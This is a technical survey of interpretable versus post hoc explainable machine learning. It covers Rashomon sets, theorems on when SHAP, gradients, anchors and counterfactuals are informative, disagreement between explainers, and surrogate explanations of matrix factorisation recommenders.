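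The argument depends mostly on its second step. If a readable model is close enough to the most accurate one, it is nearly as accurate, however few other good models there are. A larger set of good models mainly offers a wider choice of readable ones. Rudin and colleagues call the closeness assumption reasonable, partly because decision trees can approximate any function. But the trees may have to be enormous. Semenova and colleagues cite a result for functions that are constant on each of N pieces of a space with d features. It bounds the error by a multiple of N^(−1/d), so with ten features, halving the bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many pieces. Real data may need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

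The argument is more useful as a guide to when to search for an interpretable model. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is worth the effort. On all 52 datasets they examined, enlarging the model class at first reduced the best training error. After a point the error levelled off, while the share of good models in the class kept shrinking.

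### Why noisy data favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, offer a reason why Rashomon sets are often large. Outcomes in criminal justice, medicine and lending are noisy, in that people with identical records can end up differently. One released prisoner finds a job and another doesn't. The paper traces a path from this noise to simpler models:

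1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. With more variable errors, performance on the training data is a worse guide to performance on new cases, so flexible models overfit more.
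3. Analysts notice this on held-out data and switch to a simpler class.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is good, so an even simpler model may do as well.

Noise enlarges the set because it narrows the gaps between models' error rates. Reversing 20% of outcomes at random turns an error rate of e into 0.2 + 0.6e, so two models that were 2 percentage points apart are now 1.2 points apart, and more models fall within any fixed margin of the best.

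The experiments mostly support this account. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, the tree depth that performed best in validation fell. Across 19 datasets, good models made up a smaller share of more complex classes. In a further test on 12 datasets, adding noise increased the number of trees in the Rashomon set on average. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests more on such experiments than on tight theorems.

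Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits her claim to noisy problems. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, where the right answer does not depend on chance. A picture of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes additive models and carefully optimised trees as well as linear models. The broader definition matters in criminal justice, for example, because the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, a pattern that a straight line cannot represent.

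Within these limits the claim is plausible, but Rudin goes too far in saying that there is no trade-off when outcomes are noisy. Noise makes complicated patterns harder to find but does not remove them, and a flexible model with enough data may still learn them.

### When a readable model costs accuracy

In the analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues, requiring a readable model reduces accuracy when it raises the best achievable error by more than it reduces the shortfall due to limited data. This helps explain why noise matters. With m examples and a class of flexibility d, the shortfall normally shrinks like √(d/m), but if some model in the class is almost perfect, it can shrink like d/m, which is much faster. With 100,000 examples and a noisy problem, ignoring constants, the shortfall is about 0.1 for a flexible class with d = 1,000 and 0.03 for a readable class with d = 100, which gives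 the readable class an advantage. If the problem has no noise and only the flexible class contains a nearly perfect model, the flexible class's shortfall drops to about 0.01. The readable class's shortfall, still about 0.03, is then the larger of the two, and its best achievable error is also higher.

Sometimes no readable model is good enough. Rudin and colleagues say it is easy to construct cases with a tiny Rashomon set, for instance by generating the outcomes from a complicated function without noise. Even if a good readable model exists, it may be hard to find. Minimising error and size together is computationally hard in general, and CORELS is meant for large datasets but not massive ones. According to Rudin, older tree-building methods, which choose one split at a time, might use 200 conditions where five would do. A poor result from such a method is therefore weak evidence of what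 a better search would find.

Readable models also take expert time. Rudin accepts this but argues that in high-stakes settings the time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed version of the data. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. She concludes that interpretability can increase accuracy. This is a good reason to want to understand a model, but the corrected data might have helped a black box too, and post hoc explanations can also expose bad data, as LIME did with the newsgroup headers.

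Companies have a financial reason not to build interpretable models, since it is hard to charge for each use of a three-rule list. Rudin considers a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal is to make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems more practical, because nobody has to know in advance whether a good interpretable model exists.

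Images and text pose a different problem, because a rule about single pixels means nothing to a person. Rudin describes neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. They are only partly readable, because people can see which parts a network matched, but the network learns what counts as similar. Tables can also have obscure columns. *Improving Explanations* describes a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low, an explanation that helps only someone who knows what the lender means by character. Film ratings are noisy, which should favour simple models, but a matrix factorisation uses only the identities of users and films as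 input, and these are not meaningful features in Rudin's sense.

Medicine poses the most direct challenge to Rudin. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that readable models cannot adequately represent many interesting real-world problems, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average. *Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. A readable one with five variables catches 75% of cases and an opaque one with hundreds catches 85%, or 100 more in every 1,000. The paper responds that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable alternative. That may be true, but a hospital has to choose between the models it has. It should first check that the two raise false alarms at the same rate, since any model can catch more cases by sounding the alarm more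 often. If the gap remains, the case for the opaque model is strong.

Rudin and colleagues want interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, but allow exceptions where a model is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason, or where there is no practical way to build an interpretable one. Molnar and colleagues similarly recommend starting with simple models and moving to complex ones only if the gain in performance is significant and relevant.

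The argument from noise does not apply to post hoc explanation. A black box normally gives the same output for the same input, so a surrogate trained to imitate it learns from noiseless labels. Rudin and colleagues conclude that approximating an already-selected model will generally involve a trade-off between simplicity and fit, even if predicting the real outcomes does not. A seven-leaf tree can predict loan defaults about as well as boosted trees do, yet fail to match their predictions for some applicants.

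## The argument that only simple models can be explained after the fact

On a third view, post hoc explanations can work, but only for models that are already simple in some respect. If so, a developer who wants useful explanations still has to restrict the choice of model. Defenders of post hoc explanation would then be accepting a restriction without noticing, whereas people who insist on readable models accept one openly.

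*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that an explanation of a whole model cannot be both interpretable and completely faithful if the environment is complex and the model performs well. The idea is close to Rudin's point that a perfect explanation could replace the black box. If a short description reproduces every output, the model's behaviour is not very complex. But the proof covers only complete faithfulness, which defenders of post hoc methods do not usually claim. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives them some support by proving that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate over a chosen range.

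In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) conjecture that local explanations, which explain single predictions, do not escape the accuracy–interpretability trade-off. They suggest that a model can have useful local explanations for all cases only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data.

### What an explanation rules out

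Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by what a person can rule out after receiving it. Take a lender's model that scores applicants by income alone, and an applicant who earns $30,000:

1. The person starts with a class F of models that the lender might plausibly be using. Suppose F contains only straight lines.
2. The person learns that the applicant's score is 0.6. The models in F that give this score form a smaller class, F_predict, which here contains every line through that point.
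3. The person receives an explanation, for instance that the score rises by 0.01 per $1,000 at this income. The models that fit both the score and the explanation form a still smaller class, F_explain. Here it contains a single line.
4. The person now considers other applicants. Before the explanation, someone earning $40,000 could have had almost any score. Afterwards, the score must be 0.7.

The explanation is informative if step 4 can have this result. Formally, let S be a random sample of n other cases. The explanation is informative for samples of size n if, with probability above zero, the class F_explain can produce fewer patterns of predictions on S than the class F_predict can.

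Ruling out a model isn't enough if no pattern of predictions is ruled out with it. A decision tree's output is flat except where it splits, so its slope at the applicant's income of $30,000 is almost always zero. Learning that the slope is zero rules out trees that split at exactly $30,000. But a tree that splits a cent away can treat everyone else in the sample identically, so every pattern of predictions remains possible. The definition also depends on what the person already knows, since an applicant who knew the slope would learn nothing from being told it.

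This test is easy to pass, because an explanation only has to restrict predictions in a tiny region around one case, even if nobody can work out what the restriction is. Failing it is therefore a serious defect, but a good explanation has to do more than pass.

### The paired results

Günther and colleagues apply the test to SHAP, gradients, anchors and counterfactuals. A gradient gives the slope of the output in each feature. An anchor is a rule together with its precision, which is how often cases that satisfy the rule get the same outcome. A counterfactual is a case that gets the opposite outcome.

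| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with limited slope | both the slope and the speed at which it changes have known limits |
| SHAP | any decision tree | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | any decision tree, when precision is below 100% | the tree's depth has a known limit, or precision is 100% |
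| Counterfactual | any decision tree or differentiable function | the tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer case gets the opposite outcome |

Counterfactuals are also informative when the slope has a known limit and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score. If the score is well above the threshold, cases near the counterfactual must be above it too.

Two entries in the last column do not require a simple model. An anchor with 100% precision establishes the model's output throughout a region, and so does a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the closest. But in practice, the programs that search for counterfactuals find a nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the closest. For a complicated model, the guaranteed region may also be very small.

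### Two of the proofs

The proof for gradients is easy to picture with one feature. The lender's true model is a curve, and a rival model is any other curve that gives the same score at $30,000, even one that goes up where the true curve goes down. A third curve can follow the true curve close to $30,000, follow the rival outside a narrow interval around that point, and join the two smoothly in between. If the interval contains none of the other applicants in the sample, this curve has the true model's score and slope at $30,000 but gives every other applicant the rival's score. Such a curve exists for any rival and any finite sample, so the slope rules out no pattern of predictions for the other applicants.

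Limiting the slope doesn't help, because the joins can be ripples. Suppose the true model has slope 1 at x = 0 and the rival is the falling line −x. Near 0, change the rival to

−x + (1/k) sin(2kx).

At 0 the value is still 0 and the slope is −1 + 2 = 1, as required. With k = 1,000, the ripple changes no prediction by more than 0.001, and it can fade out before the next case. The combined slope stays roughly between −3 and 1 however large k is. Günther and colleagues use a more careful ripple that keeps the slope within any limit that both original models meet.

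What changes quickly is the slope itself, at a rate of up to 4k, or 4,000 in this example. Suppose instead that the slope cannot change faster than β. A model f with slope 1 at 0 must then satisfy

f(λ) ≥ f(0) + λ − βλ²/2

at any distance λ to the right. With β = 10, the output at a distance of 0.1 must be at least 0.05 higher than at 0. Any model that falls there is ruled out, so the gradient has become informative.

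SHAP is harder to fool because it depends on more than the immediate neighbourhood. Suppose the features are age and income, plotted on two axes. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for people with exactly the same age or exactly the same income, who form a cross centred on the applicant. If both features are continuous, the chance that anyone else in a sample falls exactly on the cross is zero. A deep enough tree can therefore match a rival's predictions for everyone else in the sample without changing the applicant's SHAP values. It keeps the true model's outputs on the cross, puts a tiny box with the rival's prediction around each of the other people, and uses one more box to restore the average.

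A shallow tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, and so at most eight different outputs. Some samples include all eight, which fixes the tree's average output. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and this average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average and rules out trees with a different one.

### Simple does not mean readable

"Simple" means something different in the third view than in the argument for readable models, so the third view doesn't settle the matter. A tree of depth 20 can have 1,048,576 leaves, far too many to read, yet the theorem for limited depth covers it. Similarly, the theorem for gradients covers a huge neural network if its slope changes slowly enough.

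Conversely, SHAP can be uninformative for models that count as readable. Günther and colleagues show this for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the applicant's own value, minus the curve's average height. If the curve can jump anywhere, its height at age 41 can't be inferred from its height at age 40, though someone who sees the whole curve can read off both.

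Post hoc explanation therefore needs a restricted class, but not the class of readable models. The inequality of Dziugaite and colleagues still applies. But a network with slowly changing slopes might well be more accurate than a short rule list, in which case post hoc explanation would lose less accuracy. The theorems don't show how large either loss is. They also guarantee little when the class is only loosely restricted. For a tree of depth 20, the proof shows that SHAP rules out some pattern only when the sample has about a million cases or more.

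Limiting complexity is not always enough, either. Günther and colleagues consider two features and a model that is constant in each cell of a grid. SHAP is informative if real cases are spread over the whole grid. If the two features are always equal, all real cases lie on the diagonal, and SHAP becomes uninformative for such models if their average output is zero. The SHAP values then depend on cells that no real case reaches. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) similarly proves that attributions to single features can fail even for extremely simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead.

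Developers may not have to change the model. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius, even when the model as a whole is only known to have a limited slope. A developer could train the most accurate model and then report these figures for each prediction. Where the model is erratic, the radius would be tiny and the user would know not to rely on the explanation. This seems the best option for defenders of post hoc methods, although establishing the figures for a complex model may be hard. It would also replace a loss of accuracy with a loss of coverage, because some predictions would have no useful explanation.

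### Are trained models arbitrary?

One objection is that nobody deploys a curve with a ripple at exactly the applicant's income. The theorems cover every model in a class, including many that no training procedure would produce. They also concern only what can be concluded from an explanation with certainty. If training usually yields smooth models, a positive slope is good evidence that slightly richer applicants score higher, even though it does not rule out the opposite. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities to future research. Their theorems also assume continuous features. When a lender records age in whole years, many applicants share an age, and the argument about the cross no longer works in its current form.

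Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) offer evidence on this reply in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They study methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and an average or reference output, and which treat each feature of an additive model separately. Integrated Gradients does this by adding up slopes along a path from a reference input to the case. The user has to decide between two descriptions of the model near a case, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of models is moderately rich, no rule based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing, because for any two such descriptions the class contains a model of each kind with the same attribution.

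Bilodeau and colleagues also use specially built models in their proof, but they show that errors can be common in a very simple class of models. One example is the model x² − x, where x is −1 for 30% of people, 0 for 40% and 1 for 30%. The average output is 0.6. For someone at x = 1 the output is 0, so the SHAP value of the only feature is −0.6. Yet the slope there is +1, so a small increase in x raises the output. If the model is ax² − x and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the SHAP value at x = 1 has the wrong sign whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. They prove that the error rate is at least a quarter for a wider family of such examples.

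The SHAP result is correct here, since it compares the person with the average, but people do use attributions to predict the effect of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' relative survival.

They then tested ordinary neural networks, training ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explaining 20 cases per network. One task was to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and another was whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To find the right answers, they ran the network on 20 nearby values of the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular datasets, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better than guessing. On the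 image datasets, every method was close to guessing.

So the reply is partly right, because trained networks are regular enough for some methods to work on some tables, but users could not know in advance which ones. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often quite simple, which would explain the difference from images and fit the conjecture well. The poor results for SHAP matter less to people who use it only to compare a case with the average.

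### Many explanations and direct queries

Another natural reply is to combine explanations of many cases. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors do not overlap. The picture for gradients barely changes, because one can draw a separate tiny interval around each explained case and copy the rival everywhere else. Overlapping anchors are an exception because two imperfect ones may together determine the outcome throughout a region.

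When each explanation's complexity is limited, several explanations together can still cover more of a model than one can, but the number needed to cover all of it grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose each explanation is reliable within a distance of 0.1, and every feature runs from 0 to 1. Five explanations can cover a model with one feature, but a model with ten features needs at least 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

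It may be better to query the model directly than to use attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple procedure that tries random values near the case and classes the model as sensitive if the output moves by more than a set amount. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a 1% movement when a feature changes by up to 5%. By their formula, five queries detect it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, with no false alarms. For ten features changing together, the procedure needs roughly 20,000 queries.

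This is still a post hoc method, and it does not change the model's accuracy. It works because it answers one precise question rather than giving a general-purpose explanation. But the guarantee depends on limiting the model's slope, since otherwise the model could have a narrow spike between the queried values. The same limit does not give SHAP a similar guarantee.

### Explainers that disagree

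If an explanation captured something definite about a model, we might expect different methods to agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign, rather than the raw numbers, which they knew were on different scales.

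Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets:

- On the COMPAS data, which have seven features, they explained a neural network's predictions. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants.
- On news articles, they compared the top 11 words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words appeared in the same position in both lists.
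- On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of these measures need to be compared with a baseline. Any two lists of five features chosen from the same seven must share at least three, so 60% is the lowest possible overlap. The articles average about 44 words, so chance alone would put only about 2% of the top words in the same position. Agreement of 5% or 10% would be poor but still better than chance.

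Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient and SHAP measure different things, so both can be right about a nonlinear model. They have much less room to disagree about a linear model with independent features. In the experiments, disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression, which fits the third view, though only loosely. Disagreement was also stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, which has seven, so the number of features may matter as well as the model's complexity.

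In practice, it is hard to choose between the answers. In a separate survey, 14 people who had faced the problem at work described how they dealt with it. Seven had a personal rule, such as using their favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring fidelity. The sample is tiny, but a user could not work out from any of the seven personal rules which explanation suited the question.

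*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers part of the training objective. This may well produce more consistent explanations, but the developer is then choosing a model partly for how easy it is to explain, so the claim that explanation leaves the model unchanged no longer applies.

### Debugging and disputes

How much these limits matter depends on how people use an explanation. A developer looking for faults can treat it as a hint and check it, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they retrained their newsgroup classifier without the accidental clues. If the hint is wrong, the developer loses some time. Günther and colleagues agree that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging and exploring data, and are concerned only about settings where people need to rely on the conclusions.

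Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, draw the line according to the parties' interests. A company that builds a diagnostic system and the doctors who use it both want it to work. A bank that refuses a loan and an applicant who suspects discrimination want different things, and the bank usually produces the explanation. Explanations can be manipulated, but the bank may not need to cheat, because it has so many legitimate choices:

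- On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. The bank can pick one that does not mention anything awkward.
- The bank can choose another model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression.
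- The bank can change the group with which SHAP compares the applicant. In a constructed example, this moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

An applicant can still benefit from a selected explanation. If the bank correctly says that its model would have approved the loan with $10,000 more income, the applicant has a target. But this holds only if all the applicant's other details stay the same. By the time their income has risen, they are also a year older, and without a limit on the model's complexity, the explanation gives no basis for predicting the result of a new application. A promise from the bank to honour the target would help the applicant more than the explanation does.

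A regulator is in a stronger position. An examiner must be able to query the model to check that the explanations match it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates across groups in an independent dataset. This is convincing for discrimination across many applicants, but it helps a single applicant less, because applicants rarely have such access.

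In a paper on a draft of the European Union's AI Act, Bordt and colleagues concluded that a strong legal duty to explain high-risk decisions would rule out black boxes and leave only models that are interpretable by design. They expected those models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting.

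## Rules and graphs extracted from matrix factorisation

LIME and SHAP divide a prediction among features that a person can understand, but the entries in a matrix factorisation's vectors usually have no clear meaning. A readable surrogate has to use other information, such as the relations in a knowledge base, the films a user has watched, or facts about those films. The information it uses limits what it can express, and therefore how closely it can follow the factorisation.

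### Two surrogates for a knowledge base

In 2015, Sánchez, Rocktäschel and colleagues extracted readable models from a matrix factorisation that fills gaps in a knowledge base (*Towards Extracting Faithful and Descriptive Representations of Latent Variable Models*). Each row of the matrix is a pair of entities, such as a person and a university. Each column is a relation, either a phrase found in text, such as "professor at", or a relation from Freebase, a structured database of facts. The factorisation converts the dot product s of the row's and column's vectors into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

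Sánchez and colleagues ran the factorisation on every cell and counted a relation as true wherever the confidence passed 0.5. They then trained a set of rules and a graph on the resulting 39,864 true facts, which covered 4,111 relations.

Each rule has one condition and one conclusion, for instance "if X is a professor at Y, then X is an employee at Y". To choose the rules, they scored pairs of relations by pointwise mutual information:

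log [ P(both relations hold) / (P(first holds) × P(second holds)) ].

This score is the logarithm of lift, so it is positive when two relations occur together more often than expected by chance. Swapping the relations does not change the score, so it cannot show on its own whether professors are employees or employees are professors. At a low threshold, 4,086 rules qualified. To make predictions, the surrogate starts from known facts and applies the rules until nothing new follows.

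The graph is a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of each relation depends on others. Finding the best network is computationally hard in general, and approximate methods produced little of use with more than 4,000 relations. Sánchez and colleagues therefore allowed each relation to depend directly on at most one other, which makes the graph a tree. A standard algorithm can then find the tree whose links have the largest total mutual information. Each link has its own probabilities. For example, "visit to" is true of a pair with probability 0.74 when "trip to" is true, and with probability 0.002 when "trip to" is false.

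To measure fidelity, Sánchez and colleagues treated the factorisation's predictions on test facts as correct and scored both surrogates against them. The tree did much better. Size does not explain the difference, because a tree over 4,111 relations has 4,110 links, about as many as there were rules. They suspect that the rules are too rigid. One rule leads from "play" to "win against", another from "play" to "lose to", and a third from "win against" to "victory over". So whenever one team plays another, the rules imply that the first team wins against, loses to and has a victory over the second. A probability can represent that playing a team makes a win more likely but not certain.

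The rules were easier to read, though, and one of them exposed a false link that the tree did not show, from "move to" to "contained by", the Freebase relation between a place and a larger place around it. The rule implies that a person who moves to Paris is a place within Paris. Sánchez and colleagues treat this as an error in the factorisation. Since the rules approximate the factorisation poorly, the error could also have come from the surrogate, but a developer can easily check by looking up the factorisation's confidence in "contained by" for pairs with "move to".

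This experiment measures fidelity, not accuracy, so a surrogate that corrected the "move to" error would score lower. The results are preliminary. "Easy to read" applies to single rules, and reading all 4,086 would take almost six hours at five seconds each.

### Association rules from recommendations

Peake and Wang (2018), in *Explanation Mining*, applied a similar idea to recommendation, and argued that it mitigates the accuracy–interpretability trade-off. They computed association rules from the output of a matrix factorisation. Coba, Confalonieri and Zanker (2022), in *recoXplainer*, re-implemented the method in a software library. Together with the description by Zhang and Chen, their account gives these steps:

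1. For each user, combine the films in the user's history with the films that the factorisation recommends. The combined list is a transaction, like a supermarket receipt.
2. Compute association rules from all users' transactions.
3. For a particular user, keep the rules "X, therefore Y" where the user has watched X but not Y.
4. Rank these rules by support, confidence or lift, and keep the films Y from the top of the ranking.
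5. If the factorisation also recommended one of these films, display the rule as its explanation: "Because you watched X, we recommend Y."

Peake and Wang measure fidelity as the share of the factorisation's recommendations that the rules also produce. Suppose the factorisation recommends films C, D and E, and the user's top rules lead to C, D and F. Two of the three recommendations have an explanation, so fidelity is 2/3. Film F does not lower the score, even though the factorisation did not recommend it. Keeping more rules therefore never lowers fidelity, and rules that led to every film in the catalogue would score 100%. A high score means little unless we also know how many films the rules produce.

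Peake and Wang report high fidelity on an industry dataset while maintaining the factorisation's accuracy. Coba and colleagues write that post hoc explanations commonly impose a trade-off, because a surrogate usually reproduces only some of the model's recommendations and its own recommendations are typically less accurate. Both statements can be true, because Coba and colleagues are describing the surrogate's recommendations, while Peake and Wang are describing those of the factorisation.

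The more serious objection is that a rule can justify recommending a film without showing why the model chose it. Imagine a factorisation that recommends one very popular film to 90 of 100 users, whatever they have watched. If 50 users have watched X, about 45 of them will get the popular film, so the rule from X to that film will have a confidence of about 0.9. The explanation "Because you watched X" is false, since these users would have got the same recommendation without watching X, but the fidelity measure still counts the film as explained. Requiring a lift well above 1 would remove the rule but leave the film without an explanation.

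Zhang and Chen reply that an explanation can be separate from the model without being fake. "70% of your friends bought this item" may be true and useful even if the recommender uses no data about friends. Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira build on this by running several simple recommenders alongside a complex one. When a simple recommender suggests the same item as the complex one, they use the simple recommender's explanation, which describes why the item may suit the user and does not interpret the complex model's vectors.

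This reply works for someone deciding whether to watch a film. It works less well for someone who is tired of war films and wants to know what to delete from their history, because deleting X may not change the recommendations. A developer looking for a fault in the factorisation has the same problem.

### An exact explanation for some factorisations

For some factorisations, no surrogate is needed to find out how each watched film contributed. Coba and colleagues describe a method for models trained by alternating least squares. This procedure holds the film vectors fixed while it solves for the user vectors, then holds the user vectors fixed while it solves for the film vectors, and repeats. With the film vectors fixed, the best vector for a user has an exact formula. Substituting it into the dot product gives

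predicted score for film i = sum over watched films k of cₖ × (qᵢ · W qₖ),

where qᵢ and qₖ are film vectors and cₖ is the weight that training gives to the user's having watched film k. W is a matrix computed from the film vectors, these weights and the penalty on large entries.

Take three films whose vectors have only one entry, with the values 1 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C. A user has watched A and B, all the weights are 1, and the penalty is 0.75. Then W is

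1 / (1² + 2² + 1.5² + 0.75) = 1/8.

A contributes 1.5 × 1/8 × 1 = 0.1875 to the score for C, and B contributes 1.5 × 1/8 × 2 = 0.375. These add up to 0.5625, exactly the model's score.

This is about as good as post hoc explanation gets, because the explanation is exact and the model loses no accuracy. This is possible because the score is a simple function of the user's history once the film vectors are fixed. But the method still leaves a good deal unexplained. A user with 200 films has 200 contributions, so a short explanation has to leave most of them out. Watched films usually have larger weights than unwatched ones, and in that case deleting one film also changes W, which changes the other films' contributions. The method also does not show why the vectors of B and C are similar, which depends on what other users have watched.

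Other researchers change the model to make it easier to explain. Explainable matrix factorisation, which Coba and colleagues also include in their library, adds a penalty that draws a user's vector closer to those of films that similar users rated highly. Coba and colleagues warn that this method is strongly biased towards popular films. Tao, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The FacT*, also build explanations into training, arguing that approximate explanations of a finished factorisation are not guaranteed to be faithful. These methods may work well, but their accuracy needs to be tested again because they change the model.

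### Replacing film vectors with facts about films

Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, explain a recommendation by what a film is like instead of what the user has watched. They train a separate model for each entry of the film vectors, to predict it from facts such as genre, director and keywords. They then put the predicted entries in place of the real ones and leave the user vectors as they were. If uⱼ is entry j of the user's vector and fⱼ(a) is the prediction of entry j for a film with facts a, the new model's rating is

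u₁f₁(a) + u₂f₂(a) + … + uₖfₖ(a).

Datta and colleagues call this a shadow model. They want it to match the original's vectors as well as its ratings, because ratings can match by coincidence. Take the earlier user at (1.2, 0.3) and film at (0.9, 0.5), whose dot product is 1.23. If the shadow model puts the film at (1.0, 0.1), the dot product is still 1.23, because the errors in the two coordinates cancel. But for another user at (0.2, 1.0), the original gives 0.68 and the shadow model gives only 0.30.

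Datta and colleagues built shadow models for factorisations of about 20 million ratings of 27,000 films, using facts from the film database IMDb and from a catalogue of plot devices. Decision trees predicted the vectors better than linear models did. The difference was much larger for the resulting ratings, perhaps because small but consistent errors in the linear models accumulated in the dot product. The best shadow model used trees of depth five for vectors with 50 entries. They excluded films with little or no recorded information from training and testing, so the results do not apply to obscure films. The approach must also give two films with the same recorded facts the same shadow vector, even if viewers respond to them quite differently.

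Fifty trees are hardly easier to read than 50 numbers, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the shadow model is more complex than the original, but its inputs are facts that people can understand. To explain a rating, they replace one fact about the film, such as its genre, with a value drawn at random from the data and measure the average change in the predicted rating. The user sees the facts with the largest effects, measured in stars. This explanation summarises the shadow model, which is itself an approximation of the factorisation.

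Without real users to ask, Datta and colleagues invented some whose ratings followed known preferences, such as liking a certain genre. They trained a factorisation on the ratings and scored how well the explanations matched each user's preferences, from 0 to 1. For comparison, they also scored the match with partly randomised preferences:

| Number of different preference profiles | Entries per vector | Match with true preferences | Match with partly randomised preferences |
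|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Fully random preferences scored about zero, so the explanations contained some information. But with eight or more profiles, the explanations matched the true preferences only slightly better than they matched partly wrong ones. The factorisation may be part of the reason. When Datta and colleagues hand-built a factorisation that encoded the preferences exactly, the method recovered them perfectly. If a trained factorisation has learned a user's taste badly, a faithful explanation of the factorisation should not match that taste, so this test cannot distinguish a poor explanation from a poor model.

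### Rules found by changing a user's history

Association rules computed from everyone's transactions give the same explanation to any two users who share a film and a recommendation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation*, look for rules about how the recommender responds to one particular user:

1. Take the user's five most recent items before the one held out for testing, and the item Y that the model recommends.
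2. Use a neural network trained on real histories to generate 500 slightly different histories of the same length.
3. Run the recommender on each of them and record what it recommends.
4. Fit a logistic regression that gives each item a weight for its effect on each recommendation. Older items count for less.
5. If one of the items with the highest weights for Y is in the user's real history, give it as the reason for recommending Y. Otherwise, give no explanation.

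In one example, a recommender suggests *Pulp Fiction* to two people who have both watched *The Sound of Music*. The association rule gives *The Sound of Music* as the reason in both cases, while the new method gives each person a different reason.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from 943 people and office-supply purchases from 573. They explained three recommenders, one of which combines matrix factorisation with a model of what users choose next. When they considered only the item with the highest weight, their method explained 95% to 99% of recommendations. Association rules in the style of Peake and Wang explained 7% to 14%.

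The set-up accounts for much of the gap, which is therefore less decisive than it looks. Each user contributed only five items and one recommendation, which left little data for finding association rules. On the film data, a support threshold of 0.1 meant that a pair of films had to occur together for at least 95 of the 943 users. The lift threshold was also 0.1, low enough to admit films that occur together only a tenth as often as expected by chance. With a different kind of recommender and different data, Peake and Wang may well have had much higher coverage.

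A method that finds an explanation for nearly every recommendation can still give wrong explanations. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a user who has watched A, B and C and is recommended Y. Suppose they generate only one altered history, in which another item replaces B. If the recommendation changes, the explanation is B, and if it stays the same, the explanation is A or C. Coverage is therefore 100% however the recommender works, which is why they use 500 altered histories.

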